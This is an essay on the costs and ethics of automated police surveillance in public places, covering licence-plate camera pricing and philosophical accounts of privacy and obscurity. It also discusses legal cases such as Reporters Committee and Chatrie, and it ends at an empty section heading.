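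In August 2026 Grand Prairie, Texas, approved four more Flock readers for $12,600 a year, or $3,150 each, according to Rambler Newspapers' *City approves additional surveillance cameras despite concerns* (2026). At that price 176 cameras would cost $554,400 a year, and the observers would cost 59 times as much. Bellevue, Kentucky, pays $21,600 a year for eight cameras, or $2,700 each, under its order form with Flock Safety (2026). Wylie, Texas, was paying about $4,500 a year for each of its six cameras before its council voted not to renew the contract, according to KERA News' *Wylie is getting 'DeFlocked' after city council votes against renewing traffic camera* (2026). Across this range of prices, the observers would cost 41 to 69 times as much as the cameras. Installation would change that ratio little, judging by a Fort Bend County record (2025) that lists a one-time fee of $650 per camera.

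The $50 wage is an FBI agent's from 2014, so Norfolk would not pay exactly that today. But the conclusion would hold even if that figure were much too high. At Grand Prairie's price, the wage would have to fall to about $8.40 an hour for the gap to shrink to tenfold. Flock makes a similar comparison in advertisements that the Institute for Justice found in the company's trademark filings. It says its cameras can cover 4.6 miles for less than the cost of the officers needed to do so.

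If traffic stayed at the spring 2025 rate for a year, the subscription would cost about a tenth of a cent per vehicle recorded. But the tenfold rule is hard to apply to the network. Bankston and Soltani leave out equipment because police can spread its cost over many cases, and almost all of the network's cost is equipment. If courts included it, the result would depend on how many people they divided it among. Following one suspect for a year with five cars costs $2.4 million, only about four times the price of the whole camera network. Following three suspects costs 13 times as much as the network. Even these ratios overstate the cameras' cost advantage, because cameras record a car only a few times a day, while officers following it can watch it continuously.

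When police tail people, a supervisor has to decide whether each suspect is worth the money. The fixed cost of a camera network is still a practical limit, but only when officials decide, every few years, whether to have one. After that, the expense is no reason to leave out a particular driver. In October 2026 Reno's council approved an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with the police supplier Axon that includes plate readers (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno, but city will still use license plate*).

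Police don't always pay for their own cameras. Dallas had more than 300 Flock cameras on a state grant, and Freemon and Yager (2026), in *Dallas Police looking for ways to keep over 300 Flock cameras operational*, reported that the department was looking for other ways to keep them running when the grant ended that September. According to the Institute for Justice, police in Norfolk first planned 20 cameras and raised the number to 172 as more funding appeared, without the city council's involvement. They also got free access to Flock cameras at Home Depot and Lowe's stores. These cases roughly match the prediction in Reason's *The Surveillance State, Now at Bargain-Basement Prices*, a commentary on Bankston and Soltani's essay, that governments buy more surveillance when it gets cheaper.

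### What a price comparison leaves out

A camera network gives police some capabilities they could not buy before, so comparing its price with that of older methods is not a comparison of two prices for the same thing.

Police no longer have to choose whom to watch in advance. Over four and a half months, Norfolk's cameras photographed one driver's car about 475 times and another's about 325 times. The police had never looked up either driver except in connection with the lawsuit the two brought, and no police chief would have paid a team to follow them. According to the Institute for Justice, fewer than 2% of the network's detections set off an alert. Nearly all the rest are records of drivers nobody was looking for.

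Cameras also let police search drivers' past movements. Without them, police could look back at any driver's movements only if they had tailed every driver beforehand. Judge Richard Posner, whom Bankston and Soltani quote, imagined in 2007 that this would mean hiring another 10 million police officers. Norfolk normally keeps records for 21 days, though officers can download them and keep them longer.

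An additional query costs almost nothing. Bellevue's contract has a flat annual fee and includes alerts for unlimited users, so the department pays the same however often it uses the system. The Institute for Justice counted more than 230,000 searches of Norfolk's data since May 2023. One officer used the system to try to find a missing cat, a task that would not have justified assigning five agents and five cars. New capabilities can also cost little. The same filing cites testimony that Flock's existing plate readers would soon be able to stream and record video at no extra charge to customers.

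### Collecting information and understanding it

Most of what cameras and microphones record is harder to interpret than a license plate. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired for surveillance reports where a person went, what they bought and whom they talked to, while a detective hired to spy reports what was said.

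Computers made surveillance cheap decades ago by storing the traces that phones and credit cards leave. Schneier argues that spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. In an interview for Malwarebytes' *In conversation*, he called East Germany's system of informers "incredibly manpower intensive". Software could search messages for particular words, but that was crude and easy to evade. Language models can now summarize an hour-long meeting in a page, sort millions of conversations by topic, or look for someone who passes on the same instructions to many people. Schneier admitted that the models make mistakes, but human listeners do too, and only the models can be copied a million times.

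Collecting information and understanding it are harder to separate than the detective example suggests. In a later version of the essay, *AI and Spying* (2026), Schneier describes searching location data for a phone that stays unusually close to another one, which may mean that its owner is following someone. Such a search can reveal what people are doing without anyone listening to a conversation. Public cameras raise the same issue even without sound, because models that answer questions about video reduce the labor of interpreting it.

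Automated video analysis still has a marginal cost, because a model has to process every hour of footage. Chicago's cameras produce at least 960,000 hours a day. Paying people $50 an hour to watch it all would cost $48 million a day. At a hypothetical ten cents an hour, a model would cut the cost 500-fold, to $96,000 a day, or about $35 million a year. At that price, a city might analyze only the footage from around a reported crime, so cost would still limit monitoring unless computing became cheap enough.

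### Where people are still needed

These comparisons can be criticized for counting the watching but not the work around it, such as checking alerts, storing records, applying for warrants and making arrests. Bankston and Soltani did leave out the time agents spend reviewing data, but GPS tracking remains far cheaper than covert pursuit by car when that time is included. If an agent spent an hour a day reading the GPS log, 28 days of tracking would cost $1,640 instead of $240, and covert pursuit would still cost 113 times as much.

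Alerts are a better case for the objection. Norfolk's public figures show about a million vehicles every thirty days. If just under 2% of those set off an alert, officers would receive close to 20,000 alerts in that period. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 3,300 hours every thirty days. At $50 an hour, that is about $2 million a year, nearly four times the camera subscription. The ten minutes is a guess and 20,000 is an upper limit, but checking alerts could cost more than producing them. False alerts take as long to check as true ones. An understaffed department has to ignore some alerts or shorten its list of wanted vehicles, so the number of officers still limits how many people police can stop, though not how many drivers the cameras record.

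Storage limits plate searches even less. A supplier can include it in the subscription, as Flock does in Bellevue, where the subscription covers 30 days of storage. Video takes up far more space, and the feeds available to Norfolk's police are stored for 3 to 30 days.

A warrant takes up an officer's time and a judge's, but only where the law requires one. The Institute for Justice reports that Norfolk has never required a warrant or any other prior approval for a license plate search. Since June 2025, officers have had to enter a case or call number, name the offense and type a few words about their suspicion, which takes much less effort than getting a warrant.

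The shortage of people now shows most in supervision. Norfolk's police began using the cameras in mid-2023, but nobody there read the reasons officers gave for their searches until May 2025. One officer had repeatedly typed "la la la la". The department now checks that officers have filled in every box, but not that the case numbers are real. Its representative testified that verifying them "would be entirely too time consuming" with thousands of searches a week.

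## Whether people have privacy in public

Cheaper surveillance wrongs people in public only if they have some claim not to be watched there. Many lawyers and some philosophers think people have no such claim, because anyone in the street is allowed to look at them.

### What anyone may see

The argument that people have no privacy in public starts with a passer-by who does nothing wrong by noticing a woman walk into a shop. She could complain only if everyone else had a duty to look away, and nobody could walk through a city under such a duty. The passer-by may also remember her, describe her to a friend or write about her in a diary. A camera on a lamp post records only what a person standing there could have seen. If everybody present had a right to look, and the camera only preserves what they saw, it is hard to say when anyone wronged her, and she could also have chosen to stay at home.

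When people sue over publicity, American courts largely reason that what they exposed to public view was not private. Heidi Reamer Anderson's *The Mythical Right to Obscurity* (2012) cites a couple who sued in California after magazines published a photograph of them in an "affectionate pose" at a Los Angeles market. They lost in 1953 because they had voluntarily exposed themselves to the public gaze. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, nobody is liable for watching or photographing a person walking on a public highway. Andrea Pin's *Artificial Intelligence, the Public Space, and the Right to Be Ignored* (2023) finds similar reasoning in Italy, Ireland, New Zealand and the UK. An Irish court even held that events on private premises were not private if someone with a ladder could have seen them.

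Anderson adds that exposure does a lot of good. In 2010 a bystander filmed a Seattle police officer punching a teenager during a stop for jaywalking. The video drew more than 1.7 million views and started a public argument about race and police use of force, and the department reviewed its arrest tactics. In at least five other states, prosecutors charged people who had filmed the police. Anderson fears that a right to obscurity in public would block exposures like the Seattle video.

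However, Anderson defends only private citizens who record or report what others do in public, and explicitly excludes government surveillance. A police network records everyone, unlike a bystander who films one incident because something about it seems worth filming. Her argument therefore offers little support for a searchable police archive.

The rule also has an exception that undermines its reasoning. Under the Restatement, a photographer can invade a woman's privacy by photographing her when her skirt blows up and shows her underwear, even in a public place. People nearby saw the same thing the camera recorded, and did nothing wrong by seeing it. So something can be visible to anyone present and still be private. The weak step in the argument is the move from looking to recording. Pin quotes an English judge who, in 1997, called a recording "different in kind, not merely in degree"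 from a verbal description or a sketch.

Not everyone can stay at home to avoid surveillance. Pin points out that wealthier people can live on large properties and travel by private car, while poorer people have to use public transport and shared facilities. This inequality explains the title of a chapter by Skinner-Thompson (2020), *No Privacy in Public = No Privacy for the Precarious*. Pin also mentions people in the UK who were fined after trying to avoid the cameras.

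### Practical obscurity

Suppose a woman walks into an addiction clinic on a busy street. She has no solitude, since there are people around her, and her visit is not secret, since a dozen strangers see her go in. But she is anonymous to them because none of them knows who she is. Her visit is also obscure, meaning that it is hard to find, link or understand. An employer who wanted to learn about it a month later would have to track down one of those strangers, who would probably have forgotten her. If a neighbor recognizes her, she is no longer anonymous to that neighbor, but the visit is still hard for most other people to discover.

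The best-known legal recognition of obscurity is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI kept "rap sheets", which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group asked for the sheets of four members of the Medico family, whose company a state commission had described as a legitimate business dominated by organized crime figures. The FBI released three after their subjects died but withheld Charles Medico's. The journalists wanted only what was already on public record, and argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in it.

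The justices called this a "cramped notion of personal privacy". They saw "a vast difference" between a computerized summary in one place and records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country. If the information had been freely available, they reasoned, the government would not have spent money compiling it and the journalists would not have needed to ask for it. The justices also considered that people forget. The FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80, by which time people would have forgotten many of the events on it. The Court took the phrase "practical obscurity" from the government, which was defending its refusal to release a police file.

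The ruling protects people in public less than the phrase suggests. The justices were interpreting a privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and noted that constitutional protection of privacy and the right to sue for its invasion were separate questions. They also left the FBI free to compile the sheets and share them with police forces. By the same reasoning, a government agency could refuse to give journalists a list of the clinic's visitors, but the ruling would not stop the police from making one.

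### What makes information easy to find

Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) broke obscurity down into parts that can be checked one at a time. They wrote about the internet, where they call information obscure if it lacks at least one of four factors:

- search visibility, which means that people can find the information by searching for it
- unprotected access, which means that no password or setting keeps them out
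- identification, which means that the information points to a particular person
- clarity, which means that an outsider can understand it.

In the street, the woman's visit to the clinic lacks most of these factors. Nobody can search the memories of strangers, and only the people present can see her, and they cannot identify her. Clarity depends on the building, since a sign reading "addiction clinic" makes her purpose plain, while a door shared with a dentist does not. A camera network with face recognition makes her identifiable and her visit searchable, but the visit still counts as obscure because only the police have access. That is true for her neighbors but not for an officer with a login, so obscurity has to be judged separately for each person who might search. Hartzog and Selinger (2026), in *On the Right to Obscurity*, allow for this by defining obscurity as protection that arises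 when information is hard for "some people" to obtain or interpret correctly.

In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), Hartzog and Selinger argue that different theories of what is wrong with government surveillance share a concern with the loss of obscurity. On this view, a person loses little when strangers see her in public but a great deal when an officer can search for her. They propose making surveillance harder again through legal procedures such as warrants or technologies such as strong encryption, in effect replacing the lost practical limits with deliberate ones.

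Removing someone's obscurity is not always wrong, as when police find a kidnapped child on camera. Hartzog and Selinger therefore need to explain what obscurity is for, and the 2026 essay names three interests it serves. Obscurity lets people speak without fear that everything they say will be used against them, protest without the government recording their opposition in a database, and choose what to share in intimate relationships. These interests explain why a list of addiction patients or protesters matters more than a list of people who bought umbrellas.

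### Norms of the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), examines what she calls the problem of privacy in public. Philosophers had long argued for limits on gathering personal information, but they mostly had intimate or sensitive matters in mind and neglected what people reveal while shopping, driving or walking about. Nissenbaum rejects the assumption that some information about people is so public that no privacy norms apply to it. She also denies that combining harmless facts must be harmless, which raises the separate problem of aggregation. People in public, she writes, reasonably assume that they go unnoticed or that any one observer can retain "only discrete bits of information".

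In her later work, including *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum replaces the division between public and private with norms specific to each setting. These norms cover what kind of information is appropriate in a setting, who may pass it to whom, and on what terms. For example, a doctor who learns about a patient's drinking may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. A flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum presumes that established norms are justified, but accepts that a new practice can be justified if it better serves values such as freedom, fairness and the purposes of the setting.

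### Searching for everyone who entered the clinic

Suppose a police officer with no particular crime in mind searches a camera network for everyone who entered a clinic last month. On Hartzog and Selinger's account, the change for a woman who went there is that the officer can find her visit and her name in a few seconds, when the visit was once nearly impossible to discover.

To apply Nissenbaum's account, one must first decide which setting the information came from. If it came from the clinic, medical norms restrict it to the people treating her. If it came from the street, the norms are looser, and strangers may see her and even mention her to a friend, but they do not normally give someone who was not there a list of named visitors. The search breaks the norms of either setting, though the case against it is stronger if medical norms apply.

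Now suppose someone stabs a nurse in the waiting room, and the officer searches for everyone who entered during the previous half-hour. The woman loses as much obscurity as before, because the officer again learns that she visited an addiction clinic. But police have always been able to ask witnesses whom they saw near a crime, so this flow of information resembles one most people accept. Nissenbaum's account can therefore distinguish the two searches by who receives the information and for what purpose. To do the same, Hartzog and Selinger would have to weigh the loss of obscurity against the reason for it.

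Nissenbaum's account also has a weakness, since norms can shift as people get used to cameras. In *Privacy Nicks* (2024), Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan warn that small intrusions accumulate as people adjust to each one, and that the law ends up allowing whatever people will tolerate. If patients came to expect a face-recognition camera at every clinic door, the month-long search might pass a test based on current norms. Nissenbaum could still object that the search defeats the purpose of a clinic by driving people away from treatment, but that objection would depend mostly on the purpose of medicine and little on norms about public streets.

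### A separate right to obscurity

The philosopher Shawn Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, uses "obscurity" more narrowly than Hartzog and Stutzman do, to mean a form of anonymity in which others can observe what someone does but cannot connect it to that person's identity. In one of his examples, a traveler tells a stranger her opinions and her reasons for the trip but not her name. She has given up some privacy but kept her anonymity. Kaplan argues for rights against two uses of face recognition, but he does not think anyone can demand to be anonymous at all times, since acquaintances may always recognize us.

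Software could combine sightings of an identified person's movements, companions and facial expressions into a psychological profile, which others could use to manipulate the person or to refuse them a job, housing or insurance. Kaplan holds that whoever imposes such a risk must show that it serves a purpose that justifies it, that no less risky method would work, and that the benefit is proportionate. He thinks tracking identified people fails the second requirement because less risky methods exist. Police could keep names separate from location records until a court issued a warrant, and software that detects signs of violence could send officers to the scene without identifying anyone.

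Kaplan wrongly claims that a search for one suspect would be reliable only if most citizens' faces were in the database. The Essex Police system uses a limited watchlist, so police can look for a suspect without being able to name everyone else, which helps Kaplan's case. But his proposed safeguard is less secure than it sounds, because a location trail that starts at the same house every morning can reveal whose it is even without a name. Kaplan also admits that people might find ways around such protections.

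The other use is cataloguing who attends protests, religious services or socially stigmatized activities. Kaplan thinks profiling violates privacy as many people already understand it, because a psychological profile is as intimate as a therapist's notes. He sees cataloguing differently, since marchers display their views for anyone to see. He thinks it mainly harms democracy, because people who fear reprisals may stay away and their dissent goes unheard. He concludes that campaigners should defend this kind of obscurity as a right of its own, without appealing to privacy, to avoid the argument over whether anything done in public can be private. He does not claim to have proved that obscurity and privacy are entirely independent.

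A list of people entering an addiction clinic is close to a medical record, even if nobody compiles a psychological profile from it. Kaplan's division does not account for this, because it groups stigmatized activities with protests and worship, where he thinks a list of participants reveals nothing intimate. His strategic advice may work for a political rally, but following it in the case of a clinic would mean giving up the most obvious argument, that the search exposes people's health.

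Pin also prefers anonymity to privacy, and extends it from people to places. He considers a square or street anonymous when nobody expects what happens there to be processed and remembered. This would restrict even cameras that identify no one, such as those companies can use to price a billboard by pedestrians' walking speed or to guess their wealth from their clothes. Pin would supplement anonymity with an idea from the law of confidence, in which a duty not to pass on information can arise from the circumstances, without any agreement. He grants that people do not confide in cameras, so the comparison is loose. His argument is also weaker where software only counts people, because it is hard to say whom a shop has wronged if it uses the count to decide when to open.

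### Vagueness, degree and wrongdoers

Critics can object that "obscurity" is too vague to support a right. Hartzog and Stutzman's factors partly answer this by identifying which features of a system to examine. Blurring faces reduces identification, and deleting footage after a day reduces search visibility. But the factors have no weights, so we can't use them to tell which of those changes would protect the woman more. Anonymity is easier to test, by asking whether someone can connect a record to a person. Contextual integrity is vague where two settings overlap, as they do at the clinic door. Privacy has no agreed definition either, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers defend it anyway. Vagueness is a better reason to write specific rules, such as a ban on searching for everyone who entered a clinic, than to have no protection.

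Obscurity is also a matter of degree, which makes it hard to say how much of it anyone can claim. A 2013 essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) describes a range "from completely hidden to totally obvious". It argues that making information hard to find deters people who are only mildly interested, even though a determined searcher will still find it. Another CIS piece defends a California law that lets minors delete their own posts but not copies that other people have reposted. The law cannot erase a post that has gone viral, but it makes other embarrassing material harder to find.

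This reply works well for an employer who would type in a name but would never stand outside a clinic. It works less well for the police, who can pay an agent to watch the door. At Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour, fifty opening hours would cost $2,500. However, the agent would recognize hardly anyone, and no force could post one at every clinic. Pin goes further and calls the change qualitative, because cameras make certain what used to be unlikely. A rise in probability is still a change of degree, but degrees can matter morally. A woman might reasonably accept a small chance of being recognized at the clinic and still refuse to go if she is certain to appear in a police database.

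The objection that obscurity also protects wrongdoers is harder to answer. In *Reporters Committee*, for example, the Supreme Court kept the press from obtaining the rap sheet of Charles Medico, an officer of a company that had allegedly won defense contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman. Judge Starr, in the lower court, had wanted to distinguish an inconspicuous neighbor from a public figure or a high official, but the Supreme Court adopted a blanket rule for private citizens' rap sheets.

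Obscurity also protects people from wrongdoers. In *Brokering Safety* (2026), Sharma, Kadri and Adler describe victims of abuse who change their names and move house, but whose details data brokers still sell to anyone with a few dollars. Exposing everyone would therefore help some offenders find their victims. Under contextual integrity, filming the punch in Seattle fits the norms of policing, because a police officer on duty uses public power and has to answer for it. Those norms do not require anyone to publish the name of the teenager who was hit.

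Kaplan proposes letting police identify suspects in recordings after a crime, with a warrant. This would allow a search after the stabbing at the clinic but prohibit the search with no particular crime in mind. It would also leave some offenders undiscovered, because police cannot get a warrant to investigate a crime nobody has noticed. The proposal works only if the cameras have already recorded everyone who came through the door, including the woman who was there for treatment.

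## Whether being recorded or analyzed by a machine is being watched

Under Kaplan's proposal, the cameras would still record the woman at the clinic, but perhaps nobody would ever look at the footage. In one case, the unseen recording, a camera films her at the door, and a server keeps the footage for 30 days and then erases it without any person or program having examined it. In another, the unseen scan, software compares every face with a watchlist as people arrive. She is not on the list, so the software discards her picture without showing it to anyone.

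Nobody learns in either case that she went to the clinic, and it is unclear whether anything has watched her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to a particular person or group for a particular reason. It says that dogs trained to find drugs, or hardware that detects explosives, can take part. A machine can therefore carry out surveillance, but the definition fits software that follows one suspect better than software that checks everyone once.

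### Access and control

On the access account of privacy, people lose privacy only when someone obtains information about them, while on the control account, losing control over the information is enough. The philosopher Kevin Macnish (2018) returned to this old dispute in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* because Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013 that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting internet data in bulk. Critics called this a massive invasion of privacy, but the agencies saw no invasion in holding messages that nobody read. Macnish thinks the two sides were using different definitions and that the agencies had the right one.

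Macnish imagines leaving a diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. The stranger has kept it closed and made sure nobody else read it. The owner is relieved, and Macnish thinks he is right to be, because he has kept his privacy despite losing control of the diary. In another version, the stranger has not read the diary but pretends she has and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. The owner has still lost no privacy, though the stranger has seriously harmed him.

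Macnish concludes that control is neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy. The diary example shows that it isn't necessary, because someone can lose control and keep their privacy. To support the claim that it isn't sufficient, Macnish gives the case of a person who chooses to show a friend a personal letter. The writer decides who reads the letter but has less privacy afterward, and may gladly give up that privacy for the sake of intimacy.

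Julie Inness, whom Macnish considers the control account's most thorough defender, would say that the writer has brought the friend into a private realm and lost nothing. She also objects that the access account reduces real violations to threats. A woman who hides under her bed from a man at her window would say that he had invaded her privacy, even though he fails to see her. Macnish replies that the man does invade a private space, but that having to hide from him is not a further violation. A threat to privacy can still be wrong, but this reply is less satisfying in the street, where there is no private space to invade. On Macnish's view, a woman who pulls up her hood to get past the clinic's camera has suffered only a threat to her privacy.

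In *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, Leonhard Menges (2020) defends the control account by redefining control. He argues that people keep their privacy as long as they are the right kind of source of whatever information about them reaches others. While the diary stays shut, no information reaches anyone, so its owner's privacy is intact. This answers Macnish's counterexample, but it gives up the claim that collecting unread data already diminishes privacy, which is what attracted the agencies' critics to the control account.

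On the traditional control account, the woman has lost privacy because she cannot stop the police from copying or viewing the footage, while on the access account she has lost none because nobody views it. A control theorist has to explain what control she had in the first place, since any passer-by could have seen her. The best answer is probably that she could look around before going in, and that strangers would soon forget her.

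A scan that no person sees is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether software that examines a picture has obtained the information in it. Macnish assumes that access means access by a human and leaves automated analysis for later work. But he acknowledges that if access by a machine counts, then even on the access account there was a "gross violation of privacy" involving all the data that the agencies' computers searched.

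Macnish thinks that collecting data can be harmful even if nobody reads it. He borrows a method from the ethics of risk, which is to identify who decides to take a risk, who benefits and who would be harmed. People who keep their own diaries fill all three roles. When someone else takes a diary, the new holder decides and benefits while the owner bears any harm, which encourages the holder to take risks. Macnish adds that people who cannot tell whether the authorities are looking may act as if they are. His model is Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design in which inmates could never tell whether the guard in the central tower was watching them.

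A dummy camera at the clinic door could frighten patients away even though it puts no information at risk, while a hidden camera would put their information at risk without frightening anybody. An access theorist can therefore object to the unseen recording even after the server has erased it. For 30 days the police exposed the woman to a risk she had not chosen, and they owe her a reason for that even if no harm resulted.

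### Posner's defense of machine processing

Judge Richard Posner argued in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, a 2005 opinion article in The Washington Post, that machines cannot invade privacy merely by collecting and processing data, because "a computer is not a sentient being". He added that sifting by computer protects privacy, since it keeps intelligence officers from reading most of the data.

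Posner is right that software differs from a human observer in ways that matter. A woman at the clinic has less reason to be embarrassed by a face-matching program than by a colleague who might gossip about her at work. But police use the program to gather information, and they can learn something even when it sends no alert. A month without an alert suggests that a person stayed away from the clinic if theirs is the only name on the watchlist, but it reveals almost nothing about any one person if the list has thousands of names. Either way, it reveals nothing about patients who are not on the list.

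### How filtering could leave people less exposed

Posner's practical claim that filtering keeps people from seeing most of the data is stronger than his claim about sentience. Macnish's *Unblinking Eyes* (2012) examines the practical claim for street cameras. It compares manual surveillance with full automation, in which software selects the footage and decides what to do, and also considers partial automation, in which software selects the footage and a person decides.

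In one of Macnish's examples, a camera operator named John sees his former girlfriend Jessica enter a shop that sells lingerie and sex toys. If John were standing in the street, she could notice him and come back another day, but she cannot see him behind a camera. Software that looks only for suspicious behavior would not single her out as his former girlfriend. If John were what Macnish calls a "blinkered" operator, who sees only the footage the software flags, he would probably never learn of her visit.

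An operator who sees only flagged footage also has less room for prejudice. In the British control rooms that Norris studied, operators watched nearly four in ten of their targets for no obvious reason, which they could not have done under such a limit. Filtering can also reduce the number of people who are seen. In the earlier illustration with 100,000 passers-by, the software would show officers about 12 faces and nobody would look at the rest. An operator watching the same crowd would see many more people and could linger on any of them.

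These benefits depend on how police set up and use the system. If operators can still browse the other footage, the software only adds another observer. The system also has to delete unmatched pictures at once so that they don't become an archive officers can search later. Somebody has to check why each name is on the watchlist, or John could add Jessica's. Finally, filtering has to replace watching that people would otherwise do. At a camera nobody used to monitor, it can't reduce the number of people looking, and it subjects every passer-by to a check. Norfolk's plate readers don't meet these conditions, since they keep three weeks of records on drivers nobody was looking for.

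### Errors, inferences and alerts

Macnish also worries about automation's drawbacks, including software's lack of common sense. A program that treats bending down beside a car as a sign of theft would flag somebody tying a shoelace. Models that interpret video have improved a lot since 2012, so this example is weaker now.

Macnish's worry about hidden bias has held up better. He discusses a method for detecting abandoned luggage that used people's movements to judge whether a bag's owner had left it with a companion. People walk at an average of 65 meters a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada, and cultures differ in how close together people stand. A program built around one group's habits could fail to recognize companions from another and report their bags as abandoned. Macnish infers this danger from studies of pedestrians and reports no test in which it happened. But he is right that a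 flaw in the software affects everyone it scans, whereas a prejudiced operator affects only the people they watch. The software may also be easier to correct, because one update can fix it everywhere.

An operator far from the scene is in no danger and has time to think, but may miss what people there can hear. Automation increases the distance, since people can sometimes explain themselves to an officer but not to a filter. Macnish still prefers partial automation to the alternatives. In 2012 he thought operators should keep their view of all the screens until software became good enough to justify restricting that view.

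Posner's argument also overlooks what software can infer. From a year of footage, software could work out that the woman visited the clinic every Tuesday, stopped for two months and then returned, which might suggest a relapse. An officer who read that conclusion would learn something intimate without viewing the footage, and an access theorist should count this as a loss of privacy. But the software might only raise her risk score, which a second program uses to decide whom to search at a checkpoint. The visits would then affect how the authorities treated her, even though no person learned about them. Either privacy can be lost without any person obtaining the information, or people need protection from more than losses of privacy.

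Alerts can lead to action with little human judgment. *Unblinking Eyes* warns that operators who trust the software may approve its suggestions without checking them properly. Macnish suggests tolerating some false alarms, since an operator who knows that 60% of alerts are wrong is less likely to become complacent. His suggestion is reasonable only if operators catch the false alarms before anyone acts on them.

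Macnish's figures for an American airport program show how many people a filter can inconvenience. Between 2004 and 2008, officers looked for signs of stress or deception in an estimated 2 billion people. They interviewed 14,104 and arrested 1,083, none for terrorism, so about 13,000 people were interviewed without being arrested. The officers did the filtering themselves, but an interview prompted by software is no less unpleasant.

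### The filter in *Chatrie*

In April 2026, the US Supreme Court heard arguments about an unseen software scan of Google users' location histories. Two months later, it ruled that police had carried out a search by accessing a suspect's location data. Police investigating a 2019 robbery at a credit union near Richmond, Virginia, had obtained a geofence warrant, which directs a company to find devices that were inside a given area at a given time. Google's software checked its users' location histories and found 19 devices within 150 meters of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google gave police these records without names, then further records for nine of the devices, and finally the identities of three users, including the suspect, Okello Chatrie.

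According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Okello T. Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised a version of Posner's point with Chatrie's lawyer, Adam Unikowsky. "It wasn't Google doing it. It was a filter doing it," she said, and suggested that the only search was handing the results to the government. Unikowsky agreed that nobody had gone through 500 million accounts by hand, but argued that the software was a tool people used to look inside private places. He compared each account to a safe deposit box, which the program had opened to see whether the owner had been near the bank.

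Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson asked how the initial sorting intruded on anyone's reasonable expectation of privacy. Unikowsky conceded the intrusion was "fairly limited", but said even a very small trespass was enough. The government's lawyer, Eric Feigin, replied that everyone except the 19 "might as well not have existed" from the government's perspective. Google had learned little about them except that they were not near the bank at the time.

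The lawyers also disagreed about how anonymous the 19 were. Unikowsky said his side's expert had identified three people from their movements and public records. Feigin said the expert had admitted he could not specifically identify them.

In *The Supreme Court Weighs How Much Google Surveillance Can Be Used Against…*, a commentary on the argument, Sanders responds that automation makes the constitutional problem worse because it removes the labor that once kept searches narrow. That is a good reason to worry about how many people police can search, but it does not show that the filter intruded on any one of them.

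Justice Elena Kagan asked whether Unikowsky's reasoning would make every database search a search under the Constitution. He said it would not, because Google kept a separate account for each user, which only that user's credentials could open. Kagan then asked whether everything depended on how a company organized its information. The answer matters for street cameras, because the woman at the clinic has no account of her own in the police archive. Unikowsky said that a ruling for Chatrie would not threaten the use of security video to identify suspects.

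Another of Unikowsky's arguments applies better to her case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed out that the police had asked about only a few hours in a public place. Unikowsky answered that the problem was not just "the two hours" but "the forever", meaning the government's ability to examine any period in the past. Police have a similar ability with the unseen recording, but only for the 30 days they keep it and only where there are cameras.

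Unikowsky also agreed with Sotomayor that police cannot predict whether a search will reveal something private, and said that courts must therefore judge a search by what was known beforehand. A rule about recording must likewise apply when the camera starts. The access account cannot provide such a rule on its own, because under that account, whether the woman has lost any privacy depends on whether somebody later looks at the footage.

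## Whether making surveillance easier makes it morally different

A police officer standing outside the clinic may watch one person go in, and then the next. If none of these observations wrongs anybody, it is hard to see how making them cheaper could. The argument that it can has four premises:

1. People in public used to have a valuable protection against anyone who wanted to follow, identify or catalog them.
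2. That protection rested on the difficulty of watching.
3. Automation removes the difficulty.
4. Removing a valuable protection needs a justification, even if each single observation is permissible.

If these claims are true, police and companies that automate surveillance of public places have to justify it, and pointing out that anyone could have looked is not enough. They may still have a good justification, such as finding a kidnapped child.

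Automation has removed much of the difficulty of monitoring people in public. Norfolk's cameras record a passing car for about a tenth of a cent, although officers still have to check alerts and make arrests.

Besides the difficulty of surveillance, laws and social norms also protected people. In *Driving to the Panopticon* (1995), the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman separates the material conditions of privacy, such as doors, curtains and distance, from the formal ones, which include laws, customs and manners. Passengers in a packed subway car respect one another's privacy although nothing physical stops them from staring. But manners work between people who notice each other, and social disapproval has no effect on a camera.

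Reiman also thinks that physical obstacles are more reliable than rules. When Thomas Hobbes defended absolute monarchy in 1651, crossing England took about a week from west to east and two weeks from north to south. Reiman concludes that an absolute ruler of that time was less able in practice to invade people's lives than a modern American president is, even though the Constitution limits the president's power.

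The old protection was valuable, but it hid offenders along with patients, and Reiman accepts that family privacy has often provided cover for the abuse of women and children. The protection was also unequal, since operators in British control rooms watched young men and black people far more than others. The argument is compatible with these facts because it depends only on the claim that many people who had done nothing wrong were better off because nobody could follow them all.

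Most of the disagreement is about whether removing the protection of practical limits needs a justification. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that an action that does not violate a right to privacy can't start to violate it by going on for longer, so even stalking does not violate that right. *Why Extending Actions through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy* replies that their argument fails even on their own definition of the right.

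Outside privacy, acts that are permissible individually can add up to a wrong. Anyone may telephone a stranger once, but calling them two hundred times a day is harassment, even if every call is polite. The comparison with cameras is imperfect, because the harassed person knows that one caller is targeting them, whereas a camera network records thousands of people, most of whom don't notice.

### Mrs. Aremac at her window

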